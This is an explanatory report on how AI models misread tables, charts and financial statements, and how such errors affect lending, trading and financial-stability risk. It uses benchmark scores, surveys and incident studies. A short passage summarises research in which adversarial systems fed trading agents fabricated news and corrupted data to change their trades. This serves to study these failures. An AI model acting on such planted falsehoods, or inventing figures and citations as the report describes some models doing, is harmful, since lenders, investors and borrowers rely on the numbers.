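The tests described so far ask for answers that the researchers could define neatly. *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions that professionals had met in their own work, along with the original PDFs. It has 100 tasks, ten from each of ten fields, including finance. As with Surge AI's chart test, the team kept only difficult tasks, here those on which at least two leading models made a serious mistake, such as giving a wrong answer or missing a decisive piece of evidence.

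An expert wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task, covering what the answer must contain and what it must not claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash marks each criterion separately without seeing the PDF. Models work without tools, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion. Its score is the average pass rate over five runs.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol came first on GDP.pdf with 30.7 per cent. By late November, Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard had GPT-6.1 Sol first with 35 per cent and GPT-6 Astra second with 34.2. Artificial Analysis ran the same test separately, and its *GDP.pdf Benchmark* lists a similar top score, 33.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. Over the same months, the best score on single charts without tools rose by more than 25 points, so better chart reading brought little improvement on whole documents.

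#### How strict marking affects the score

A model can fail a task while meeting most of its criteria, so a score of 35 per cent doesn't mean that 65 per cent of the statements in the answers were wrong. In Surge AI's launch post, GPT-5.5 passed 25 per cent of the tasks but met 76.76 per cent of the criteria. Mistral Large 3 passed only 2 per cent of the tasks but met about half of the criteria.

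Pulse, a company that sells document-extraction software, counts 1,275 criteria in the test, or about 13 per task. If GPT-5.5 had met each criterion independently with a probability of 76.76 per cent, it would have passed about 3 per cent of the tasks. It passed 25 per cent, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in certain tasks. This helps a bank if it can identify those tasks.

Averaging scores over criteria can also overstate a model's performance. One task asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. A footnote changes one company's date, which takes that company off the list. A model that ignores the footnote can still name most of the companies correctly, but anyone who relies on its list will get the wrong answer.

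#### What the models missed

The most common mistake was taking a value from the wrong row or column, particularly in tables with merged cells or several levels of headings. In finance tasks, models took values from the neighbouring column or the wrong field of a note, and lost track of columns when a table continued on the next page. Longer tasks were not reliably harder, and some of the hardest were one-line questions about a single table or figure.

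Garre and colleagues give no counts of the different mistakes and explain that most failures could not be divided cleanly into reading and reasoning. In one insurance task, models read the main clause correctly but answered that the policy covered an accident, without looking for the exclusion that ruled out coverage. They failed to find the passage because they lacked the background knowledge that insurance policies have exclusions to check. A credit analyst needs similar knowledge to look in the notes for a guarantee that doesn't appear on the balance sheet.

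Two companies have tested whether better extraction helps. Reducto, which also sells software for reading documents, reports that adding its output raised accuracy on GDP.pdf by 9 percentage points. Pulse reports that many more answers pass when the model works from an accurate extraction of the document. Both companies benefit from showing that extraction matters. Even if the strict pass rate rose by the full 9 points, a model that passed 30 per cent of the tasks without Reducto's output would still fail about six in ten.

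### Spreadsheets and complete assignments

A spreadsheet removes the problem of reading digits from an image, because each cell stores its exact value. In September 2026 Surge AI published GDP.xlsx, which, according to Surge AI's *Blog*, has 70 tasks in 12 fields. Models must follow the evidence through a workbook and produce answers that a professional could rely on. The company's DAYJOB: Finance goes further and gives agents complete assignments in corporate finance, banking, credit, investing and real assets. The late November scores on Surge AI's leaderboards, in per cent, were:

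| Model | GDP.pdf | GDP.xlsx | DAYJOB: Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.0 | 22.0 | 33.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 22.9 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.4 | 29.1 | 40.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6 | 30.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 28.4 | 38.3 | 30.5 |

The highest score on GDP.xlsx is only 38.3 per cent, although no model had to recognise a digit. This suggests that reading is not the only obstacle in PDFs either. A model can still take a value from the wrong cell, overlook a sheet or misunderstand the question. The comparison is loose because the two tests have different tasks, so one score should not be subtracted from the other. A direct test would give models the same questions about the same accounts, once as a scan and once as a spreadsheet.

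The models' ranking also changes. GPT-6.1 Sol is first on GDP.pdf but eighth on GDP.xlsx, where Gemini 4 Argon leads by 8 points. A bank that receives both scans and spreadsheets might do best with a different model for each. The leaderboards may also be out of date. Surge AI's blog reported on 18 November that Gemini 4 Neon leads on both finance and GDP.xlsx, but the tables don't list Gemini 4 Neon.

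Scores on complete assignments have risen much faster than scores on PDFs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.8 per cent on DAYJOB: Finance and GPT-6 Astra scored 37.3 per cent, but the two models are less than 4 points apart on GDP.pdf. One possible reason is that agents can reopen files and check their work, while GDP.pdf allows no tools. Another is that developers have trained the newer models specifically for long assignments. Surge AI, which sells training data as well as publishing tests, reported in September that training Kimi K2.7 on GDP.pdf improved the model's work on a different set of professional tasks.

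The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, failed more than half of the finance assignments. The pass rate also depends on the mark required to pass. Surge AI's related test for tax work has 50 assignments with 1,789 files, about 36 per assignment. An attempt passes if it earns at least 95 per cent of the marks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest score, passing 10.8 per cent of the time.

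## How a misread number changes a financial decision

A misreading costs a lender money only if it changes what the lender does. Suppose a borrower has net debt (borrowings minus cash) of 420,000 thousand, and the loan terms limit net debt to 4.0 times EBITDA. With this year's EBITDA of 120,000 thousand, the ratio is 3.5, which is within the limit. If a model instead reads 102,000 thousand from the prior-year column, the ratio becomes 4.12 and the borrower wrongly appears to breach the limit. A lender still deciding on the loan may turn the borrower down, and if the loan is already in place, a breach may allow the lender to charge more or demand repayment.

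The ratio passes 4.0 only when EBITDA is below 105,000, so many other misreadings of the same accounts leave the decision unchanged:

| Misreading | EBITDA used | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120,000 | 3.50 | within the limit |
| Prior-year column | 102,000 | 4.12 | false breach |
| Wrong digit in EBITDA | 129,000 | 3.26 | within the limit |
| Wrong digit in revenue (842,400) | 150,000 | 2.80 | within the limit |
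| Lost bracket on costs | 1,504,800 | 0.28 | within the limit |
| "In thousands" missed for both debt and EBITDA | 120,000 | 3.50 | within the limit |

The missed unit scale cancels out because it affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. If the model missed the scale for EBITDA alone, the ratio would be 3,500, which is obviously wrong.

The borrower will probably get a false breach corrected quickly, since it has the accounts and a strong reason to object. It has no such reason when the reported ratio is too low. Suppose EBITDA falls from 120,000 to 100,000 next year while net debt stays the same. The true ratio is now 4.2, but a model that reads the prior-year column still reports 3.5. The mistake that raises a false alarm when EBITDA is rising can therefore hide a breach when EBITDA is falling, which is when the bank most needs to detect one.

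### How calculations change the size of an error

The effect of a misreading also depends on what the lender does with the number. In each row below, one input is 1 per cent too high:

| Calculation | Misread input | True result | Result with the error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: 400 + 80 | 80 | 480 | 480.8 | +0.2% |
| Ratio: 420 ÷ 120 | 120 | 3.50 | 3.47 | −1.0% |
| Difference: 812.4 − 692.4 | 812.4 | 120 | 128.1 | +6.8% |
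| Growth from 100 to 104 | 104 | 4% | 5.04% | +26% |

A sum dilutes the error and a ratio passes it on roughly in proportion. A difference enlarges it, because the error stays the same size while the result is much smaller than the inputs. If $a$ has a relative error of $\varepsilon$, the relative error in $a - b$ is

$$\varepsilon \times \frac{a}{a-b}$$

For the borrower's revenue and costs, the multiplier is 812.4 ÷ 120, or about 6.8. If the bank calculates EBITDA from revenue and costs instead of reading it from the page, a revenue figure 1.9 per cent too low would be enough to cause a false breach.

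Valuations can enlarge the error again. If a company's cash flow grows at a constant rate forever, a textbook formula values the company at next year's cash flow divided by $r - g$, where $r$ is the return investors require and $g$ is the growth rate. If $r$ is 8 per cent, growth of 4 per cent gives a value of 25 times next year's cash flow, and growth of 5.04 per cent gives 33.8 times. A 1 per cent misreading therefore raises the multiple by 35 per cent. Few analysts would assume that one year's growth lasts forever, but any forecast that extends a misread growth rate also enlarges the error to some degree.

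Losing a number's minus sign makes the total wrong by twice that number. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* includes an invented bank statement on which a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees reduces the balance from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250. If software treats the payment as a receipt and recalculates the balance, it gets 3,090,250, which is 960,000 too high. A lender that requires at least 2.5 million in cash would wrongly conclude that the company meets the condition.

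When a loan sets a limit on a ratio, an error changes the result of the test only if it moves the ratio across that limit. If the limit is 4 and the true ratio is 3.5, the model has to understate EBITDA by more than 12.5 per cent to cause a false breach. At 3.95, an understatement of just over 1.25 per cent is enough. A bank that can't check every figure therefore benefits more from checking borrowers close to a limit, although this won't find a large error that makes a troubled borrower look safe.

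Binding errors can reverse a conclusion even when every digit is right. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on SEC filings, describes a model that recalled two percentages correctly, 70 and 65, but swapped their years, turning a fall into a rise. Swapping the borrower's two columns would do the opposite, turning EBITDA growth of 17.6 per cent into a fall of 15 per cent. In another case from the same test, a model failed to extract a company's current assets and current liabilities and invented figures instead, which reversed the comparison of the company's ability to pay its short-term bills. The most complete binding error is to use another company's accounts. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes a model that analysed Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel technology company, using the statements of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing firm.

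### From errors per figure to errors per page

A small error rate per figure can mean a much larger one per page or per loan file. If a model gets each fact right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among $n$ facts is

$$1 - p^n$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 preserved 97.23 per cent of the marked facts in the *FINCRITICALED* test by He and colleagues. The test's pages have 11 marked facts on average, so at that rate about 27 per cent of pages would contain at least one error ($1 - 0.9723^{11}$).

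The experts who reviewed transcripts from six other models found far fewer bad pages than the formula predicts:

| Model | Facts preserved (%) | Pages with an error, by the formula (%) | Pages with a critical error, by expert review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.92 | 29 | 15.7 |
| MinerU2.5 | 94.64 | 45 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 92.67 | 57 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 81.65 | 89 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71.68 | 97 | 52.9 |
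| Gemma 3n | 65.68 | 99 | 74.5 |

The main reason is probably that errors cluster. A model that drops a paragraph loses every fact in it, and a hard page can cause several errors. Llama 4 Maverick got about 3.1 per cent of facts wrong, which is 34 errors per 100 pages. Spread at random, those errors would affect about 29 pages. In groups of about two, they would affect 16, which is what the experts found. They can't affect more than 34 pages, so the formula's estimate of 29 is close to the worst case.

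The number of facts per page also varies. Two of He and colleagues' example pages have 23 and 65 marked facts, well above the average of 11. Suppose that nine pages in ten had 5 facts and the tenth had 65, which would give the same average. Even with independent errors, Llama 4 Maverick would then make a mistake on about 22 per cent of pages instead of 29, because many of its errors would fall on the same crowded pages.

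The two columns also come from different samples and different judges. The 50 or so pages that the experts reviewed for each model may have been easier than the rest, or the experts may have been more lenient than GPT-4o. For Llama 4 Maverick, the experts found a critical error on 8 of 51 pages, while the formula predicts about 15. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, and it is even less likely to explain why all six models did better than predicted.

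Errors also cluster across pages. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* points out that pages of one document, or statements from one account, aren't necessarily independent observations. A faint scan or an unusual layout affects a borrower's whole file. For a given error rate, a bank should therefore expect fewer files with errors than the formula suggests, but more errors in each.

The borrower's ratio is calculated from borrowings, cash and EBITDA. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 miscopied one number in 70. At that rate, if a bank calculated the ratio for 1,000 loans, about 42 ratios would contain a wrong number if errors were independent, and about 14 would if all three numbers were always miscopied together. These counts include only copying errors, so binding errors would add to them. Most of the wrong ratios might still lead to the right decision, depending on how many borrowers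 are near the limit.

### Mistakes that carry over to later steps

Errors can also become harder to notice as they move from one step to the next. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) gives an example from a receipt dated 7/6/2016. An OCR program read the date as "7/0z018", which is clearly not a date. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model, then extracted the date from the OCR text as "7/02/2018", which was still wrong but looked like a normal date.

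*When Tables Go Crazy* (Mouilleron, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Its test, Scribe Finance, has 1,204 questions about French fund prospectuses and the short information sheets that investors receive. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 drafted the questions, and a French financial expert checked every one, rewriting or removing 75 per cent of them.

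There are 501 questions about text, 488 about images of tables, 128 about charts and 65 in conversations of 5 to 10 turns. The last 22 are special cases with implicit reasoning or unusual terms. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered them without showing any working. In the conversations, each model answered once with the correct earlier answers in front of it and once with its own. The percentages of correct answers were:

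| Model | Text | Tables | Charts | Conversation, correct earlier answers | Conversation, own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.4 | 80.0 | 45.3 | 73.8 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.0 | 85.8 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 50.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 88.4 | 51.7 | 34.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 89.0 | 85.0 | 48.4 | 73.8 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 89.8 | 85.8 | 61.7 | 86.2 | 58.5 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 87.8 | 71.7 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 46.2 |

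The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Scores on the special cases ranged from 27.3 to 72.7 per cent, but a single question changes a score by 4.5 points.

Every model did much worse on charts than on tables. The type of question explains some of the gap. About half of the table questions had only two possible answers (yes or no, true or false), compared with about a quarter of the chart questions. A model that guessed on these questions and got all the others wrong would score about 25 per cent on tables and 13 per cent on charts. That 11-point difference is smaller than all the gaps in the table, which range from 17 to 40 points.

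In the conversations, every model lost accuracy when it had to build on its own answers. The losses ranged from 11 points for Pixtral-12B to 28 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model. Larger models did not clearly do better, since the largest had the lowest score.

In one of the conversations, a table gives the value of a $10,000 investment after one year as $15,890 in a favourable scenario and $10,980 in an intermediate one. The user asks what $25,000 would become in the favourable scenario ($39,725) and then how far that exceeds the intermediate result ($12,275). If a model chooses the wrong option of $34,725 for the first question, correct subtraction gives $7,275, and the closest option for the second question is "approximately $7,625". The error grows from 13 per cent in the first answer to about 40 per cent in the second because the dollar error is similar but the correct answer is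 much smaller.

Mouilleron and colleagues conclude that early mistakes lead to wrong answers later. The comparison supports this, but they don't report accuracy for each turn, so it isn't clear how many later errors followed from an earlier one. Correct earlier answers also help a model by giving it an intermediate result. With only 65 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the test can't rank the models on conversations, though the drop appears in all six. Language models graded the answers, including Gemma-3-27B, which was also one of the models tested.

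These models are smaller or older than those a bank would probably choose today, and a model that shows its working might catch more of its own errors. But asking a model to correct itself may not be enough. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* reports that models often responded with confident "corrections" that repeated the original mistake. A bank can reduce the risk by asking for each figure in a fresh request with the page attached, and by using ordinary software for the calculation.

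### Experiments that feed in wrong information

The loan example is a calculation and doesn't measure how often misreadings change decisions. Measuring that would require replacing correct figures in real loan files with typical misreadings and counting how many approvals, interest rates or valuations change. No one appears to have published such an experiment for a credit or valuation model.

*FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether language models notice errors in financial statements. It takes internally consistent statements and changes one line item by a chosen percentage, up or down at random. In one variant, it also rounds the altered figure to match the rest of the statement, so that stray decimals don't reveal the error. A bank could use the same altered statements to test how such errors affect its own credit model, by recording the model's decision before and after each change.

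Researchers have come closer with trading agents, which are language models that choose trades, but they mostly used deliberate manipulation. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a system called AutoRedTrader that wrote fake financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. Of these items, 69 per cent reached the agent's decision and 26.7 per cent changed the trade. About six in ten of the items that reached the decision therefore left the trade unchanged, which fits the idea that many errors don't affect decisions. In another study in the survey, altering headlines on a single day lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 at worst.

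*TradeTrap* (2025) fed agents fabricated news and corrupted data. The agents traded more often, concentrated their money in fewer positions and suffered severe losses in simulations on past prices. These results probably overstate the harm from an average misreading, because an attacker chooses the most damaging lie and a misreading can affect any figure. But they show that the agents had no reliable way to reject bad information.

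*StockBench* (2025) tested trading agents with some of their information removed. An agent based on Kimi-K2 earned 1.9 per cent with full information, 1.4 per cent without news, and 0.6 per cent without news or company fundamentals such as earnings. An agent based on GPT-OSS-120B lost 1.2 per cent with or without news, and 3.4 per cent without news or fundamentals. Once news was removed, returns were 0.8 and 2.2 percentage points lower without the fundamentals, but these differences are small enough to be luck. A wrong earnings figure could do more harm than a missing one, because the agent would act on it.

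Faster decisions leave less time to catch an error. *Agentic Trading* (2026) argues that a fabricated earnings report can pass through an agent's tools and become a trade before anyone verifies it, because automated fact-checking takes seconds and some trades take milliseconds. The paper doesn't measure this. A loan decision usually takes days, which leaves time to recheck the document.

### When many firms use the same model

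If ten lenders each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a figure, and their errors are independent, the chance that five or more misread it is about one in 40 million. If all ten send the same page to the same model and get the same output, there is a 1 per cent chance that all ten are wrong. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but when the shared output is wrong, no lender has a correct figure that might expose the mistake. This matters most for listed companies, because thousands of investors may read the same slide deck.

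Several studies have measured how often language models make the same errors, though on text rather than financial pages. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore be less of a safeguard than it seems.

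For forecasts, the overlap is large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 1 would mean that the errors always moved together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran ten agents on the same model. If the correlation between errors is $\rho$, then $N$ forecasters are worth

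$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.679, the ten agents were worth about 1.4. Together they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2.

Forecasts may exaggerate how often models share errors when reading documents. A surprising event makes all forecasters wrong together, but a printed figure is on the page for any model to read. Different kinds of model also made different errors on the *FINCRITICALED* pages. But models clearly share some misreadings. The misplaced labels in *TerraArt* caused shared errors, and every model missed the thin bands in Chartography. Models seem more likely to share errors when a page is misleading or faint than when it is clear.

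Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared judgments affect job applicants. Up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors explain only part of the difference. Borrowers could face the same problem if several banks use the same model and it misreads a borrower's accounts in the same way each time.

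Financial stability bodies have warned about shared dependence on AI for some time, but their warnings are based on market structure, not on measured misreadings. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, wrote for the European Central Bank (ECB) that widespread adoption could increase herding, in which investors all make the same trades. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that heavy reliance on a few outside providers adds to operational risk. In the same issue, Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) examines how banks and asset managers use AI. According to a summary by EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), it found that the same technology can expose firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.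 A lender and a fund manager who never compete could therefore both rely on the same misread figure.

The Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks across the G20 economies, consulted in June 2026 on sound practices for AI, including managing supply-chain concentration (Orrick, 2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026). Bailey was talking about cyberattacks, which stop systems from working. A misread table is harder to notice because the model keeps running and returns a normal-looking number.

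There is some evidence against herding. dig.watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulated markets in which agents based on language models behaved less uniformly, but also less predictably, than some other AI systems. That result concerns how agents choose trades. If a shared model misread an earnings figure, the agents would all be working from a wrong number, even if they responded to it differently.

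## Surveys, incidents and human error rates

The tests described so far measure how often models misread pages that researchers chose. They can't show how many wrong figures get past a firm's checks and reach someone who relies on them. Two software companies asked finance staff about this in 2026. Both sell tools for checking or tracing figures, so they gain if customers worry about AI errors.

### The 2026 surveys

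Workiva, which sells software for company reporting, surveyed 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, including 847 C-level executives such as chief financial officers. According to Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026), 26 per cent of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. The press release paraphrases the question, as does FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, which dates the survey to May and says that internal audits "of AI use" had detected errors that had reached investors, external audiences or company boards.

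Some press coverage misreported the finding. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, reported that the audits caught the mistakes before they reached anyone outside, the opposite of what Workiva published. Associations Now (2026) attributed the 26 per cent to all respondents instead of the executives.

In the same survey, 84 per cent of executives were confident in the accuracy of AI output in an annual report, even without human review. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* splits this into 45 per cent very confident and 39 per cent somewhat confident. The two headline figures are compatible, because an executive can be somewhat confident in AI and still have seen it make a mistake. As few as 10 per cent of executives may have given both answers (84 + 26 − 100).

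The 26 per cent is a share of executives, and it is compatible with very different error rates. If every company sent out 30 AI-assisted documents, each with a 1 per cent chance of containing an error, about 26 per cent of the companies would send out at least one error. The result would be about the same with 300 documents and a 0.1 per cent chance. The survey also counts only errors that an internal audit found, so a company that never audits its AI use has nothing to report.

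Macabacus' *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of respondents "believe" an AI-generated error reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past 12 months. The headline mentions only clients. The respondents came from the 75,000 users of Macabacus, which makes software for building financial models and presentations. The release doesn't give the number who replied or the exact question.

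Many of the 62 per cent were guessing. According to the release, 46 per cent said an error had "probably" gone out without anyone catching it. Randall (2026) treats this as 46 per cent of the 62 per cent in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, which would mean about a third of all respondents gave a firmer answer than "probably". If it means 46 per cent of everyone, only 16 per cent did. Randall also reports that 38 per cent were confident no such error had occurred. Since 62 and 38 add up to 100, people who didn't know either had to choose one of the two answers or are missing from the total.

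Neither survey separates misreading from other errors. An "AI error" could be a figure read from the wrong column, a faulty formula, an invented source or a false statement in the text.

*88% Report Errors in Data Feeding AI* (2026) reports a survey of 500 US professionals in document-heavy work. Parseur, which sells data-extraction software, commissioned it. Nearly 69 per cent of respondents found errors in data taken from documents sometimes, often or very often. The 88 per cent in the title supposedly found them "at least sometimes", which doesn't match the 69 per cent unless it includes people who answered "rarely". The question also covered data typed in by hand, so the survey doesn't isolate machine errors.

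Accounting Today cites a broader survey by the accounting firm Schellman, in which 65 per cent of respondents reported AI-related incidents or near misses at their organisations within 24 months. In another, by the software company OneStream, 72 per cent said that bad data had cost their organisation at least $500,000. Misread documents may account for some of those losses, but neither survey shows how much.

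### Incidents that reach securities filings

Company filings might seem a more reliable record than opinions. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested this in a peer-reviewed study. They started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms that draws on media reports. Of its 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could match 307 to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they found:

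| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3 |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0 |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6 |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2 |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. Counting such mentions is therefore a poor way to count failures.

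The study's low total is fairly reliable. A second person who classified a sample of the incidents disagreed on all three legal cases, but this leaves the total for the first two rows between five and seven. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the remaining incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed. With a sample of 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

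The incidents that appeared in filings mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing its business of buying and selling homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car unit. Neither loss came from misreading a document. None of the 57 generative AI errors in the sample appeared in a filing.

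The ratio of 4 in 307 is not a reliable basis for assuming about 77 incidents for every one in a filing, because it covers only incidents that had already attracted publicity. A misread EBITDA in a loan file is invisible to anyone outside the bank. The sample also has little to do with lending. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and none of the ten companies with the most incidents is a bank. A missing disclosure also doesn't show that a company broke the rules, because securities law doesn't require companies to report every failure.

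Incident databases also have gaps. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, in *Bubble, Bubble, AI’s Rumble*, cite the fall in Japanese and US shares on 5 August 2024, which the International Monetary Fund linked to algorithmic trading. It was front-page news but was missing from the existing AI incident database. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents and concluded that AI developers and users report too few of them. Databases that can miss a stock market plunge are unlikely to contain many errors as small as a wrong digit.

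### Why there are so few public cases of misreading

No well-known public case appears to fully document a model's misreading of a table, scan or chart that led to a loss, correction or restatement. Full documentation would include the original page, the model's output, the decision or publication that used it, and the later correction.

The best-known AI errors in professional reports involve invented citations. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* describes how Deloitte Australia partly refunded the Australian government in October 2025 for a report with invented citations. A similar incident followed at Deloitte Canada a month later, and in May 2026 EY Canada recalled a report in which up to 60 per cent of the references were affected. These cases show that unchecked AI output can get through a large firm's review, but they don't show how often models misread figures. Invented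 citations are also easier for outsiders to detect than misread figures, because anyone can search for a cited paper, while discovering that 102,000 should have been 120,000 requires access to a borrower's accounts.

Harmful misreadings might be rare even if misreadings are common. At the copying error rate used earlier for the debt ratio, a bank with 10,000 loans would have up to about 420 ratios containing a wrong number. If one in 20 of those put the borrower on the wrong side of the limit, and staff caught nine out of ten of these cases, about two wrong decisions would remain. The last two rates are invented for illustration.

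Randall reports that 85 per cent of respondents to the Macabacus survey spend at least half an hour checking AI-generated models and content before they go to a client. But time spent checking is weak evidence that they catch the errors, and Workiva's executives were describing errors that got through.

Unreported errors probably explain much of the rest. A bank that finds a misread figure in its own files can correct it without telling anyone, and it may not know that a model was responsible. If a file contains 102,000 where the accounts have 120,000, a model may have read the prior-year column, or an analyst may have swapped two digits while typing. Unless the bank recorded where each figure came from, it can't tell a year later which happened, and an investigator may attribute the mistake to clerical error.

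The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that misreading does no harm, but better evidence against frequent, very large losses, which would be harder to keep out of a company's accounts or the courts.

### How people compare

A model's error rate matters to a lender mainly in comparison with the alternative, which is usually an analyst. For charts, ChartMuseum (2025) provides a direct comparison. People answered 93 per cent of its questions about real charts correctly, and 98.2 per cent of those that are easiest to answer by looking at the shapes, lines and colours. The models on its leaderboard date from 2025. Five of them scored as follows, in per cent:

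| | Visual questions | Text questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.2 | – | 93.0 |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | 52.6 | 89.4 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 53.7 | 88.6 | 62.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.6 | 88.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.4 | 41.5 | 26.8 |

The best models scored about 30 points below people overall and about 45 points below them on visual questions. People did better on the visual questions than on the rest, but every model in the table did much worse on them than on text questions.

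This comparison is fair for 2025, but it probably exaggerates the gap between people and current models, given how much scores on Chartography rose during 2026. In newer tests by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4 per cent on ChartMuseum's charts, but this can't be compared directly with the human score of 93 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 10 points higher in those tests than on the leaderboard, which suggests that they used an easier selection or more lenient marking.

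The volunteers behind the human score dragged markers on a screen and placed them with pixel precision. Singh and colleagues estimated that people's readings by eye were off by 10 to 20 per cent, so the score also doesn't mean that people read unlabelled bars to within a few per cent. An analyst with measuring software should be compared with a model that can crop images and run code, and an analyst working by eye with a model that has no tools.

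#### Tagged filings and commercial databases

A lender can avoid reading the page by using XBRL tags or buying the figures from a data company. Thomson Reuters' *XBRL cuts AI errors in reading company filings, study finds* describes research in which tagged data virtually eliminated scale errors, such as a model mistaking thousands for millions. That result doesn't show how often the tags are wrong. A fair test would check the page reader's output and the tagged data against the printed accounts and count the errors in each.

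Commercial databases are harder to check against the accounts because data companies can change figures on purpose. A company may remove one-off costs from EBITDA to make businesses easier to compare, or replace last year's figures after a restatement. Counting every difference as an error would overstate the database's error rate. Comparing the database with the accounts is fairer for items with little room for adjustment, such as total assets as first reported.

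#### Typing figures by hand

For printed figures, the natural comparison is with a person who types them into a spreadsheet. Journal of Accountancy's *Finance leaders have trust issues with their data* describes a 2024 survey in which 68 per cent of finance staff said that manual work left their organisation vulnerable to errors that could undermine decisions. The survey result reflects opinions about risk and doesn't measure how often staff make errors, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's one miscopied number in 70 might be better or worse than a bank's own staff would manage on the same pages. Error rates from other kinds of typing, such as entering survey forms, are a poor substitute because the typist doesn't have to choose between two years' figures or find a unit scale at the top of a table.

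Some organisations use double entry, in which two people type the same figures separately and software flags every difference. (Double-entry bookkeeping is something else.) An error then survives only if both people type the same wrong number. Suppose each gets 1 per cent of figures wrong, their errors are independent, and two wrong entries agree one time in ten. The share of figures with an undetected error is

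$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. The software would flag about 2 per cent of figures for someone to settle. But if a fifth of each person's errors come from a confusing heading that misleads both of them in the same way, about one figure in 500 is wrong without a flag. Double entry is therefore much better at catching slips of the finger than binding errors.

A fair comparison sets a single run of one model against a single typist, and double entry against two different models whose disagreements go to a person. If an analyst's work normally gets a second review, the model's output should get one too.

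A bank can compare its analysts' error rate with the model's by having both extract the same figures from the same files. A third person would settle every difference and check a sample of the figures on which they agree. To distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent reliably, the bank would need about 800 figures from each, or roughly 70 loan files with a dozen figures apiece. Distinguishing 1 per cent from 1.4 per cent would take about 10,000 figures, or more than 800 files. Both estimates are for independent errors, and the bank would need more files if errors cluster.

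## Checking a number against its source

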